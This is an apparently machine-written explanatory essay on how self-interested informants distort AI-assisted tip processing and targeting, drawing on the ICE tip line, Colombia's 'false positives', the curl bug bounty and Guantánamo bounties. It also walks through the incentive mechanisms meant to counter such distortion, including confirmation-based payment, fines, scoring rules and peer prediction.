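# Self-interested informants and the manipulation of AI-assisted oversight and targeting

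## Informants with a stake and the AI systems that read their reports

An informant is any person, organisation or AI system whose report others rely on because they cannot observe the matter themselves. Police use informants to learn about crimes that no officer saw, armies use them to find fighters who live among civilians, and regulators depend on companies to describe what happens inside the companies' own laboratories. A report is self-interested if its author stands to gain or lose by what the reader does next, as many informants do. Such a report may still be true, and the people with a stake in a matter are often the only ones who know about it.

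AI systems now process many informants' reports before officials act on them. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to read, summarise and answer questions in ordinary language, can condense far more reports than a small staff could read carefully. These systems are used in both targeting and oversight. Targeting means choosing the people or places against which a state will use force, arrest or detention. Oversight means checking and correcting what an AI system or its developer does. An undetected false report can get the wrong person detained, or keep a faulty AI system in use because its developer described it too favourably.

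### Four cases and the usual motives

Suppose a landlord wants a tenant out and reports her to the immigration authorities. If he knows that she lives in the country lawfully but reports that she doesn't, he is lying. If he reports that her visa ran out last year but leaves out that she has since obtained another, he is telling a selective truth, because every sentence is true but the reader still draws the wrong conclusion. If he believes and repeats a neighbour's mistaken story, he is making an honest error, though his interest may have contributed, since he had little reason to check a story that suited him. If the tenant really is in the country unlawfully and he reports it accurately because he wants the flat, he is making a true report for gain.

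The threat of prosecution for false statements can deter only lying. Fact-checking exposes lies and errors, but it can miss a selective truth, because the stated facts are correct. A true report made for gain contains nothing false or misleading to expose, but it is objectionable because a private person has chosen whom the state acts against. For example, an employer may report only the workers who complained about their wages and be right every time.

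Money is the simplest motive. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, runs a public tip line. Near the top of the online form, ICE says it may pay for information used in criminal investigations but does not guarantee payment. People who are in trouble themselves may inform in return for leniency or protection, as when a suspect trades names for a shorter sentence. Both bounties and prison informants contributed to the files on men held at Guantánamo. ICE also openly expects some informants to seek a commercial advantage. In its *Supporting Statement A Suspicious/Criminal Activity Tip Reporting*, sent to the White House budget office in December 2025, ICE predicts that firms will welcome an easier way to report violations that hurt business. A firm undercut by a competitor that hires illegally could profit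 from reporting it truthfully.

ILRC's *Comment in Response to the DHS/ICE Notice of Revision* (2023) gives the clearest examples of informants who want to remove a rival or keep control of a victim. In this letter, the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, an advocacy group, urged the agency to drop the form. It describes abusive partners who threaten to have their victims deported, employers and landlords who retaliate against workers and tenants, and people who act from racial or religious hatred. It also discusses the targeting of political activists, citing a 2017 press report that the tip line had received a report about protesters in the Texas House. The letter doesn't count false tips. The closest figure it gives is that 6,689 people who contacted the National Domestic Violence Hotline in 2020 raised concerns about immigration status. This measures how many people an abuser could threaten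 with deportation, but not how many abusers do so.

### From the informant to the decision

A report typically passes from an informant to a collector, into a record, through an AI system, and on to a person who decides. An outsider can follow all five steps at the ICE tip line, whose staff have used an LLM tool supplied by the data-analysis company Palantir since 2 May 2025. ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), lists the tool in its inventory of AI uses as *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, according to a public copy of the inventory.

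ICE's reporting form does not prompt informants to state their motives. The version used before a December 2025 revision required their location, the type of violation, and whether they had already told another agency. Giving a name was optional. It had no question about how they knew the accused or whether they had quarrelled with them. A warning at the end said that false information can lead to a fine or prison, but this has limited effect on anonymous informants.

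Whether a collector learns more depends on the channel. Callers speak to an analyst who, according to ICE, follows no prescribed script and so can ask about a divorce or an unpaid debt. A web tip reaches the tip line's staff in the informant's own words, without an interview. Anything he left out stays missing unless somebody contacts him, which he can prevent by remaining anonymous.

The third step, the record, preserves more about the informant's device than about his reasons. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the FALCON Tipline* (2012) describes a system that predates the LLM tool by more than twelve years, and details may have changed since. Staff noted callers' phone numbers, even when callers asked for anonymity, and the website captured each visitor's internet address, browser and referring page. These traces could show that ten tips came from one computer, but not that its owner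 was the accused person's former husband. Tips that a supervisor declined to pursue stayed searchable for other investigators, and the agency proposed to keep tips for ten years.

At the fourth step the LLM writes a short English summary of each web tip, whatever the tip's language, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. The agency calls the summary a BLUF ("bottom line up front"). DHS says the models are commercial, have had no further training on agency data, and "interact with tip submissions". It does not specify whether they also receive the informant's internet address or earlier tips. If they receive only the text, their input contains nothing about the informant except what he chose to write. A one-line summary of the alleged crime may leave out even some of that, such as the remark "she still owes me money". This risk is inferred from the design, and the entry includes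 no test that would confirm it or rule it out.

People make the decision at the fifth step. ICE's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) says that analysts search government databases, write a report and send it to the office responsible for the area and the type of offence. (Tips about immigration-benefit fraud, such as sham marriages, go to analysts at a separate agency.) Under the 2012 procedure, a supervisor first judged whether a tip was "actionable", meaning serious or detailed enough to justify following it up, and a malicious tip can be both. The main protection was later verification. DHS wrote that agents always investigate and verify a tip before acting on it against anyone, but this is a statement of policy, and the assessment has no figures on how often verification cleared the accused.

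The volume of tips explains the appeal of automation. ICE expects 515,358 tips a year and allows 30 minutes of staff time for each, a total of 257,679 hours, or the work of roughly 125 people. It raised its estimate of the hours the public will spend filling in the form from 35,637 to 94,482 because it expects more informants. DHS had announced in June 2025 that the tip line would get more money and staff, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*. The December 2025 revision of the form then added thirteen optional fields, mainly for police officers who send tips. These cover details such as the subject's charges, vehicle and identification numbers, and none concerns the informant. PolicyRisk's *ICE Seeks More Time on Departure Notification Form* (2026), a digest of federal notices, lists a further revision, with comments due by 4 November 2026, and says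 it aims to make reporting easier and clearer.

### What the public inventory covers

In its entry for the tool, DHS lists the purpose (to reduce the manual work of reviewing and sorting tips), the two outputs and the vendor, and says that the tool handles personal data. DHS does not say in the entry whether the tool, or the analyst who uses it, takes into account an informant's motive or past accuracy.

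The questionnaire is part of the explanation. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the questions for every agency in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), and none of them concerns whether the people who supply a system's information are trustworthy. Agencies must answer the questions about testing before launch, independent review, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed uses that they themselves judge to be high-impact, and DHS classed the tip tool as "not high-impact".

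Under the governing memo, quoted in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), an AI use is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes that certain law-enforcement uses meet this test, but officials may determine that a particular use does not. DHS made that determination for ELITE, another Palantir tool, and published a reason. It also filed the tip tool under law enforcement but classified it simply as "not high-impact", with no reason given in the entry.

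There is a fair case for the label, because the model recommends and summarises, an analyst can open the full tip, and several people act before any arrest. But DHS lists as a benefit that staff can "more quickly identify and action" tips in urgent categories, and analysts see the summary before they review the details. An informant who wants a fast response therefore has a reason to describe something the model will classify as urgent. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the "principal basis" test extremely narrow, and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, proposed the simpler question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Both were discussing the test in general, but the tip tool would clearly count under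 Friedler's question.

A stricter label might have changed less than one would hope, since the risk-management fields across DHS records were more than 80% empty, as Hendrix (2026) found in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. Hendrix counted 238 uses, 55 of them high-impact. Several agencies altered their inventories around a compliance deadline in April 2026, but the DHS totals were the same in August, when AI Analytics rebuilt the government-wide list in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. Individual entries may have changed, but the equal totals give no sign of a general reclassification.

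The inventory also fits the definition of a self-interested report, because DHS describes its own systems to the office that oversees them, and a lower classification means less work for it. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found 66 uses missing from earlier mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition.

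### When a motive changes the weight of a report

How far should a report move its reader? The answer depends on two quantities. The base rate is the share of a population that really has the property being reported, before any report arrives. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. A rule of probability known as Bayes' theorem combines them:

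odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented town of 10,000 people, 100 smuggle goods. The base rate is 1%, so the odds that a given resident smuggles are 1 to 99. A smuggler has a 40% chance of being named in a tip, and an innocent resident has a 2% chance. A given smuggler is therefore 20 times as likely to be named as a given innocent resident. Multiplying the original odds by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 20 to 99 after a tip, or a probability of about 17%. The tip line receives 40 true reports and 198 false ones, so most of the people named are innocent. If one resident in ten smuggled, a tip with the same likelihood ratio would be right about 69% of the time.

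An informant's motive affects this calculation only by changing the two probabilities of a report. In the table, the town stays the same and the informants' motives vary.

| Why people report | Chance of a report if guilty | Chance of a report if innocent | Likelihood ratio | True and false reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular stake | 40% | 2% | 20 | 40 and 198 | 17% |
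| A stake that doubles all reporting | 80% | 4% | 20 | 80 and 396 | 17% |
| Grudges against neighbours | 60% | 12% | 5 | 60 and 1,188 | 5% |
| Victims who want the smuggling stopped | 60% | 2% | 30 | 60 and 198 | 23% |

Each report in the second row is exactly as credible as before, even though every informant has a stake, because true and false reports grew in the same proportion. The number of innocent people named still doubled, which matters to them and to the staff who must clear them. Victims have as strong an interest in an arrest as anyone, and their reports are the most credible in the table. A motive lowers the value of a report only when it makes false reports more likely relative to true ones, as grudges do here. Discarding every report from an interested party would therefore remove the victims' reports in the last row along with the grudge reports in the third.

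Analysts often check the personal details in an accusation, but confirming them does little to show that the accusation is true. Any former partner knows where the accused lives and works and what car they drive, and would get these facts right whether the accusation was true or invented. The likelihood ratio of such details is therefore close to 1, and the odds of guilt barely change. When an informant reports selective truths, the relevant likelihood ratio is the one for the conclusion the reader will act on. For example, a true statement that a visa has expired can be weak evidence that the person has no right to stay.

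A US statute bars immigration officials from ruling against a victim of domestic violence or trafficking solely on information from the abuser or the abuser's household, and DHS guidance quoted by ILRC tells staff to treat such information as "inherently suspect". Officials don't have to prove that the information is false, but they need to know who sent it. ILRC argues that anonymity makes this impossible. That is somewhat too strong, since an analyst taking a tip by phone can ask the caller, and a database search may show that the accused has applied for protection as a victim. ILRC's argument does hold for an anonymous web tip about someone who has never applied.

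To estimate the likelihood ratio for the tips it receives, ICE would have to record how each one turned out and compare the results by type of informant. In its December 2025 statement, ICE says it does not intend to use or publish statistics from the collection.

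## How payment changes the truth of reports

A bounty is a reward promised for a captive, an accusation or a discovered fault. People with useful information often keep quiet because they are afraid or because reporting takes effort. Governments and companies offer bounties to encourage them to report, but the money also attracts people who know nothing useful.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 men in a district are fighters. Informants name 30% of the fighters and 0.1% of the other men when nobody pays them. Then the army offers a reward for every name, and informants name 50% of the fighters and 2% of the others.

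| | Unpaid | Paid per accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters named | 30 | 50 |
| Other men named | 10 | 198 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 75% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of an accusation | 300 | 25 |

The reward brought in the names of 20 more fighters and 188 more innocent men, over nine for each additional fighter. At $5,000 a name, the army spends $1.24 million in total, or $62,000 for each fighter it would not otherwise have heard about.

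False accusations rise faster than true ones because anyone can name a neighbour, while an informant must know a fighter to name one knowingly. The district also has 99 innocent men for every fighter. For the paid accusations to stay 75% right, the share of innocent men named could rise only from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

Whether the paid list is worse depends on how the army uses it. An army that only wants to know whom to watch may prefer 50 fighters among 248 names to 30 among 40. If it detains everyone on the paid list, it locks up 198 innocent men instead of 10.

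### What an interested adviser can credibly convey

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a reader can learn from an adviser with a stake in the reader's decision, when the adviser can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Their paper, *Strategic Information Transmission*, founded the study of what economists call cheap talk.

In a simple example, a village head knows how serious the local threat is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A commander knows only that every level is equally likely, and wants to send a share of his reserve equal to the threat. The village head wants him to send 0.1 more, because soldiers spend money in the market.

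If the commander believed exact figures, the village head would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. The commander could subtract 0.1 from every figure, but then the village head would add 0.2, and so on. The commander therefore can't rely on any exact figure.

A vaguer report can still be honest and useful. Suppose the village head reports "low" when the threat is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The commander's best responses are the averages of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. At a threat of exactly 0.3, the village head wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. He prefers the response to "low" below that threat level and the response to "high" above it, so he never gains by lying. This report cuts the commander's average squared error by 63% compared with hearing nothing.

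In general, let *b* be the gap between what the adviser and the reader want. When every level is equally likely, the largest number *n* of distinct reports that can stay credible is the largest whole number for which

2*b* × *n*(*n* − 1) < 1

A gap of 0.01 allows seven distinct reports, 0.05 allows three and 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more, only one is left, so the report conveys nothing. Communication can fail completely even when the gap is small. If the reports are uninformative, the reader is right to ignore them, and an adviser whose reports are always ignored has no reason to make them informative.

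A flat payment for each accusation is an extreme case, because the informant wants the same response whatever the truth is. In the pure theory, such accusations would be worthless. The paid accusations in the district still have a likelihood ratio of 25, because most people have some reason not to lie. They may have a conscience or fear the accused man's relatives.

*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) extended the problem to a machine-learning system that receives a whole dataset from an interested party. In one example, a lender's system learns from three loan records how much weight to give income and credit score. The true records lead to a weight of 1/3 on each, but the person supplying the data wants 13/30, which would make loan scores more favourable, and he may submit any records he likes. The system cannot check the records, but it has information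 about what he wants and uses it to work out which true datasets could have led him to submit them.

When the parties disagree about a single number and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the limit is again 0.25. For other continuous distributions, the number of distinct reports can't exceed 1 + (width of the range ÷ 2*b*), rounded down. With a range of 1 and a gap *b* of 0.1, that cap is six, although the village head could give only two distinct reports when all values were equally likely.

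A model with many parameters leaves more room for honesty, because the parties may disagree about only some of them. In the loan example, the informant wants both weights to be higher by the same amount, so he and the lender disagree about the sum of the weights but agree about the difference between them. He can then report truthfully which factor matters more, and by how much, while staying vague about the overall level. Aryal and colleagues proved that this works if the disputed and undisputed parts are statistically independent.

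They also tested their algorithms on four real datasets about credit, loans, school admissions and a census, with two simple kinds of model. When they varied the size of the conflict, the informant did better on average, for every dataset and model, by reporting strategically than by sending something the system would ignore. The gains varied widely, and in the weakest case strategic reporting did better in only half the trials. When they added noise to the reports, the gains on the census data turned negative.

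The theory assumes that the system has accurate information about the nature and size of the informant's interest. In data poisoning, by contrast, the system trains on the false entries without discounting them. A model that reads only the text of an ICE tip has little basis for working out how much to discount it, because the text need not mention the informant's motive.

### Colombia's "false positives"

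The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model can only choose what to say, whereas some Colombian soldiers who gained by reporting dead guerrillas also created the evidence, killing civilians and presenting them as guerrillas. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) studies the rewards that the army offered from 2003 to 2008 under President Álvaro Uribe, which included money, leave, medals and better chances of promotion.

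A secret Colombian directive of November 2005 set prices for killed and captured fighters. The money was meant for outside informants, but the directive did not explicitly exclude soldiers, and some received it. It set no limit on the number of rewards for low-ranking guerrillas, and units could justify a killing with intelligence gathered afterwards. Some units lured or abducted civilians, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these cases "false positives". The UN human rights office estimated that the army may have killed as many as 5,000 people this way.

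Acemoglu and colleagues counted cases in 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using records that a Jesuit research centre compiled from the press, the clergy and other local observers. The average municipality had 0.010 cases a year before 2003, 0.132 from 2003 to 2008 and 0.007 afterwards. Incidents in which government forces killed real rebels rose only slightly when the rewards began, from 0.41 to 0.44 a year.

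The thirteenfold rise coincided with the rewards, but other things changed too. Peace talks had collapsed and the guerrillas had withdrawn to more remote areas. After 2008 the government removed the incentives, but it also dismissed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors, and the press was watching closely. The researchers therefore compared places where the rewards should have had stronger and weaker effects. Colonels who commanded brigades had more to gain than generals, since promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. A faked combat death was also easier to pass off as real where courts were weak. The researchers measured the weakness of courts by the share of complaints about public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff.

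False positives rose more in municipalities where colonels commanded a larger share of brigades and in those where courts were weaker. Neither group had shown a different trend the year before. Killings of real rebels did not rise more where courts were weak. This counts against the explanation that the extra civilian deaths were accidents caused by harder fighting, which should also have killed more rebels.

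The estimated effects are modest. There would have been about 6.5% fewer cases with generals in command everywhere, and about 10% fewer with the best courts everywhere. Acemoglu and colleagues say their estimates are not causal. The comparison supports the view that career rewards and weak checks contributed to the rise, but it can't show how much of the rise the rewards caused.

Their model shows why checking matters more as rewards grow. In the simplest case, where faking kills makes real fighting neither easier nor harder, an officer's effort at faking equals

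π × *s* × α ÷ *c*

Here *s* is the reward per reported kill, π is how much the officer cares about it, *c* is how costly faking is, and α, between 0 and 1, is how easily a fake passes as real. Doubling the reward doubles the amount of faking. If no fake ever passed, α would be zero and there would be no faking, however large the reward.

### The curl bug bounty

Software makers pay bug bounties to people who report security flaws. curl, a free program for moving data across networks with roughly 30 billion installations, ran a bounty from April 2019. When its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the bounty on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The share of submissions that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

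Many of the bad reports came from language models, which can describe a plausible flaw that does not exist. In *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", and the project suspected AI was involved in many others. The team had to investigate each report before rejecting it. Payments stopped on 31 January 2026.

curl paid for confirmed vulnerabilities, so it did not reward the false reports it caught. The flood came anyway because false reports had become nearly free to write. The average reward was about $1,150, so a report with a one-in-fifty chance of success was worth about $23. That is poor pay for two days of studying code, but good pay for five minutes with a chatbot. The sender also ignores the hours that volunteers spend on the other forty-nine.

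In February Stenberg wrote that the inflow of reports had dropped substantially. But by April, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them involved AI, 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, and slop was no longer a problem. He had not predicted these changes.

It is unclear whether ending the payments raised the quality of reports, because the AI tools were improving at the same time, and maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Payment alone doesn't explain the original flood of reports either. According to figures that Stenberg obtained from HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, volumes rose sharply at curl but were flat or fell slightly at other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails.

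Some evidence suggests instead that money attracts careless senders in particular. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a large platform for paid bounties, more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In the same month curl, which no longer paid for reports, began to receive mostly good ones. The comparison is imperfect because Bugcrowd covers very different software and clients.

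True reports can also overwhelm a reader. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, and the team refused all vulnerability reports during July. Stenberg judged in daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the pause had gone well, although it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. He explained on daniel.haxx.se that since 26 October the project has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused new submissions because people were finding flaws faster than projects could repair them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It had spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on repairs.

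### Rewards that produced true reports

Bounties have also led governments to people they were looking for. In 1995 an informant led agents in Islamabad to Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, and in 2003 another revealed the house in Mosul where Saddam Hussein's sons Uday and Qusay were hiding. The US State Department paid both informants. In both cases it was looking for particular people and could confirm their identity without relying on the informant. An informant who pointed to the wrong house would have earned nothing. A central weakness of bounties in Afghanistan and Pakistan after 2001 was that people could collect them by calling any man a fighter, without such a check.

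The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers under much stricter conditions. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), to earn an award a whistleblower must provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is 10–30% of the money the authorities collect. One whistleblower gave substantial help but received nothing because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of the final order.

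In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. One person received about $2 million for information that led the SEC to open an investigation into a possible ongoing fraud. Awards more than doubled the following year, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026), an article for a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

These conditions make it hard to profit from a false report, but they don't keep weak reports out. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It refused awards to 275 claimants and barred five people from the programme, which it can do after three frivolous award claims. These figures don't measure what share of the tips was true. An accurate tip can earn nothing because the penalty is under $1 million or investigators already had the information.

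A whistleblower who is paid a share of the penalty could let a fraud grow in the hope of a larger award. The SEC can reduce awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025. It reduced four more because the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it.

### Paying only after confirmation

The SEC and curl both paid for reports only once they were confirmed. Paying this way requires that the truth eventually comes out, and that whoever confirms a report does so independently of the informant and has no stake in the result. A Colombian commander who wanted more reported kills, for example, was the wrong person to confirm them. If the evidence is another paid informant's statement, confirmation may only repeat the original error.

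Even checks done in good faith sometimes confirm false accusations. Suppose an agency pays $5,000 for each confirmed accusation and mistakenly confirms one in ten false ones. A false report then earns $500 on average, which is enough to tempt someone who can invent one in an afternoon. Paying only on confirmation lowers the return on lying but leaves it above zero, unless the checks catch every false report or reports take money or effort to produce.

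Software projects have made unfounded reports harder to submit. A good report to curl includes a reproducer, a small program that makes the flaw appear on the maintainers' own machines. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub, which hosts software projects, asks researchers for a working proof of concept and tells them that one validated finding will earn more than ten speculative ones. The sender now does much of the checking, and the maintainers no longer have to take the claim on trust. An informant who accuses a man of belonging to a militia cannot supply comparable proof.

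### Penalties and random audits

To make a false report lose money on average, the agency can audit some reports and fine the authors of false ones. Let *R* be the reward, *p* the chance that the agency catches a false report, and *F* the fine. An informant who is caught also forfeits the reward. A report that he knows to be false then earns, on average,

(1 − *p*) × *R* − *p* × *F*

A false report loses money on average only if the fine, *F*, is greater than *R* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, where *R* is the reward and *p* is the share of false reports caught. With a $5,000 reward and 10% of false reports caught, the fine must exceed $5,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or $45,000.

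| False reports caught | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $5,000 |
| 25% | $15,000 |
| 10% | $45,000 |
| 5% | $95,000 |
| 1% | $495,000 |

If the informant has already spent the reward and the agency can't recover it, the figure in the 10% row rises to $50,000. The chance of being caught is the share of reports the agency audits multiplied by the chance that an audit exposes a false report. If an audit exposes a false report half the time, the agency must audit one report in five to catch 10% of false reports, or about 50 of the 248 names in the district. It must also choose them at random, because if it audits only reports that look suspicious, informants will learn to write convincing ones, and language models make that easy.

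A fine just above the threshold deters known lies but not guesses. With a fine of $46,000, anyone who thinks an accusation has more than a 2% chance of being true still gains on average by making it. To discourage everyone who is less than 75% sure, the fine would have to be $195,000. A fine that large would also silence honest witnesses who are 70% sure, and it would silence more if audits could wrongly condemn true reports. Some of the 20 additional fighters in the example would then go unnamed.

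The calculation assumes that informants can pay. Few people who sell names for $5,000 have $45,000, and the agency can't fine informants it can't identify. curl had a similar problem. Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He then tried bans, but a banned user could open a new account the next day, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Public shaming helped somewhat.

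A deposit avoids the problem of collection, because the informant pays before anyone reads the report. Stenberg considered an entrance fee but rejected it for the time being, because international payments and refunds would have created more work and a fee would have kept out some people with real findings. A refundable deposit could also keep out a poor informant in a war zone, who may know a great deal but have no money.

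Deterrence also depends on how likely informants think they are to be punished. Acemoglu and colleagues quote Philip Alston, a UN investigator, who cited estimates that as many as 98.5% of alleged killings by Colombian security forces went unpunished. Alston wrote that soldiers knew they could get away with murder. Economists Ernesto Cárdenas and Edgar Villa had earlier modelled the policy as a choice of bonus, audit rate and punishment, and concluded that the government had favoured bonuses over audits and punishment.

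### Scoring a stated probability

A bounty for accusations asks for a yes or no, so an informant who thinks a man is probably innocent may still accuse him. A proper scoring rule asks for a probability instead, and pays in such a way that people earn most, on average, by stating what they really believe. The best-known one comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Adapted to a $5,000 reward, it pays

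$5,000 × (1 − (outcome − stated probability)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the man is a fighter and 0 if he isn't. Suppose an informant thinks there is a 20% chance. Stating 20% earns him $4,200 on average, stating 90% earns $1,750, and stating 0% earns $4,000.

Under this rule, someone who knows only that 1% of the men are fighters can name strangers at random, state 1% for each, and earn about $4,950 per name. The agency can fix this by paying only for the improvement over a forecast of 1%. A random guesser then earns nothing on average, while someone who identifies a fighter with certainty earns about $4,900. But an informant who is certain and wrong now owes the agency about $5,000, which brings back the problem of collecting money from him.

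Scoring rules also assume that the payment is the informant's only stake. In the example, stating 90% instead of 20% costs the informant $2,450 on average. If the arrest of a business rival is worth $10,000 to him, he will accept that loss.

The agency also has to learn whether each man was a fighter, including the men whom informants rated as unlikely fighters. If it investigates only the high ratings, it can never score the low ones, and informants will notice that high ratings lead to payment.

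### Paying for agreement between informants

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* in 2005 for cases where nobody will ever learn the truth. It scores each report by how well it predicts what another informant reports.

Suppose that half of the men in a group of suspects are fighters, and that two informants observe the same suspect separately. Each is right 80% of the time. An informant who sees signs that the man is a fighter should expect the other to see such signs with probability 68%. If he sees no signs, that probability is 32%. The agency turns his report into one of these forecasts and pays him according to its score under Brier's rule, measured against the other informant's report. If the maximum payment is $5,000, an honest report earns $3,912 on average and a false one $3,264, provided that the other informant is honest.

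The agency needs to know the base rate and how accurate the informants are, but it never needs to know who is a fighter. The two informants must also have made separate observations, and neither can have an outside stake worth more than the $648 difference.

Collusion defeats the scheme. If both informants call every man a fighter, each earns $4,488, more than they would earn by being honest. They don't need to meet to do this, since "always accuse" is an obvious rule to settle on.

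A later refinement, published by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, scores two informants by how often they agree about the same man, minus how often their reports about different men agree. Two informants who accuse everyone now earn nothing. The honest pair agree about the same man 68% of the time and about different men 50% of the time, so they score 18 points. But if half of the suspects come from a rival village and both informants accuse exactly those men, they agree about the same man every time and about different men half the time. They score 50 points for acting on a shared prejudice, the most of the three pairs.

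Language models could produce the same pattern without a conspiracy. Stenberg noticed that curl now receives very detailed duplicate reports of a kind that people writing separately would not produce. Many describe real flaws, but two people who give the same code to the same model may also submit the same mistake, and paying for agreement would reward both people.

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that prove more common than people predicted. The idea is that people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do, so a true opinion tends to be "surprisingly common". If 40% of villagers say that a man fought and the typical prediction was 25%, a "yes" earns the logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47, and a "no" earns the logarithm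 of 60/75, or −0.22.

Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common, meaning more common than respondents predicted, requires many respondents who share the same background beliefs and form their opinions separately. In a village where three people know the truth and everyone else repeats rumours, the surprisingly common answer may be the latest rumour. An organised group can also answer "yes" to an accusation while predicting that few others will. Its members lose part of the reward for accurate predictions, but they make the accusation look surprisingly common.

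Two brothers who want a neighbour's land might accuse him of having attended a training camp ten years ago. The camp no longer exists and left no records. An agency that pays on confirmation will either pay nothing, even if the story is true, or accept one brother's word as confirmation of the other's. An auditor has no evidence to prove that they lied, so the fine never applies, and a scoring rule has no outcome to score reports against. Peer prediction would pay the brothers for telling the same story.

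## What the Guantánamo records show about bounties and prison informants

The brothers' story about a vanished training camp resembles many of the accusations against men the United States has held at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. The prison there opened in January 2002 and had held 779 men by December 2008. Much of the information about them came from captors, rivals and fellow prisoners, who often had something to gain. Lawsuits and a leak later made thousands of pages of records public, so outsiders can trace some reports from the informant to the decision.

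### From capture to file

Other captors handed most of the men over to the United States. In *Empty Evidence*, Hegland (2006) reviewed government files on 132 prisoners and tribunal transcripts for 314. The largest group came from indiscriminate sweeps for Arabs in Pakistan and passed through several captors before reaching the US military. American interrogators questioned prisoners at air bases in Afghanistan and again at Guantánamo, in some cases over several years.

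In June 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could challenge their detention in federal court. The Pentagon responded by setting up Combatant Status Review Tribunals, panels of three officers who decided whether a man was an "enemy combatant", meaning anyone who had been part of or supported the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces. Before each hearing, officials wrote the detainee an unclassified summary of the evidence. An example in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Summary of Evidence for Combatant Status Review Tribunal* (2004) places a man on the front lines with a Kalashnikov rifle and at a prison uprising in the city of Mazar-e-Sharif, without naming a source for either claim.

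The prison's commanders also wrote secret threat assessments for their superiors at US Southern Command in Miami. Joint Task Force Guantanamo's *JTF-GTMO Detainee Assessment* (2008), for instance, recommends keeping Bashir al-Marwalah in detention. The assessments date from 2002 to early 2009, according to NPR (2011), when officials were deciding whether to hold each man, send him to another country or prosecute him.

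The tribunals seldom overturned the military's earlier judgment. By June 2007 they had classified 534 men as enemy combatants and cleared 38, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Combatant Status Review Tribunal Summary*. Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues, in *Guantanamo*, found that the government had called no witnesses, and that the officers always presumed the classified evidence to be reliable and refused every request for a witness from outside the prison. In three of the 102 case records they reviewed, officers found that the man was not an enemy combatant, but the Pentagon convened new tribunals, which eventually found that all three men were. An Army officer who had served in the process alleged that the tribunals were pressured to rely on vague evidence. The Justice Department denied this in a court filing described in JURIST's *DOJ response to CSRT allegations* (2007).

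### What the bounty offers promised

US forces advertised rewards on leaflets, several of which appear in *Report on Guantanamo Detainees*, a 2006 study by Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues from Seton Hall University's law school. One leaflet promised "wealth and power beyond your dreams" and millions of dollars, enough to look after the reader's family, village and tribe for life, for help in catching al-Qaeda and Taliban "murderers". Another, printed as an imitation banknote, offered about $4,285 to anyone who helped to capture a Taliban or al-Qaeda fighter. A third advertised a reward for information about the groups' leaders.

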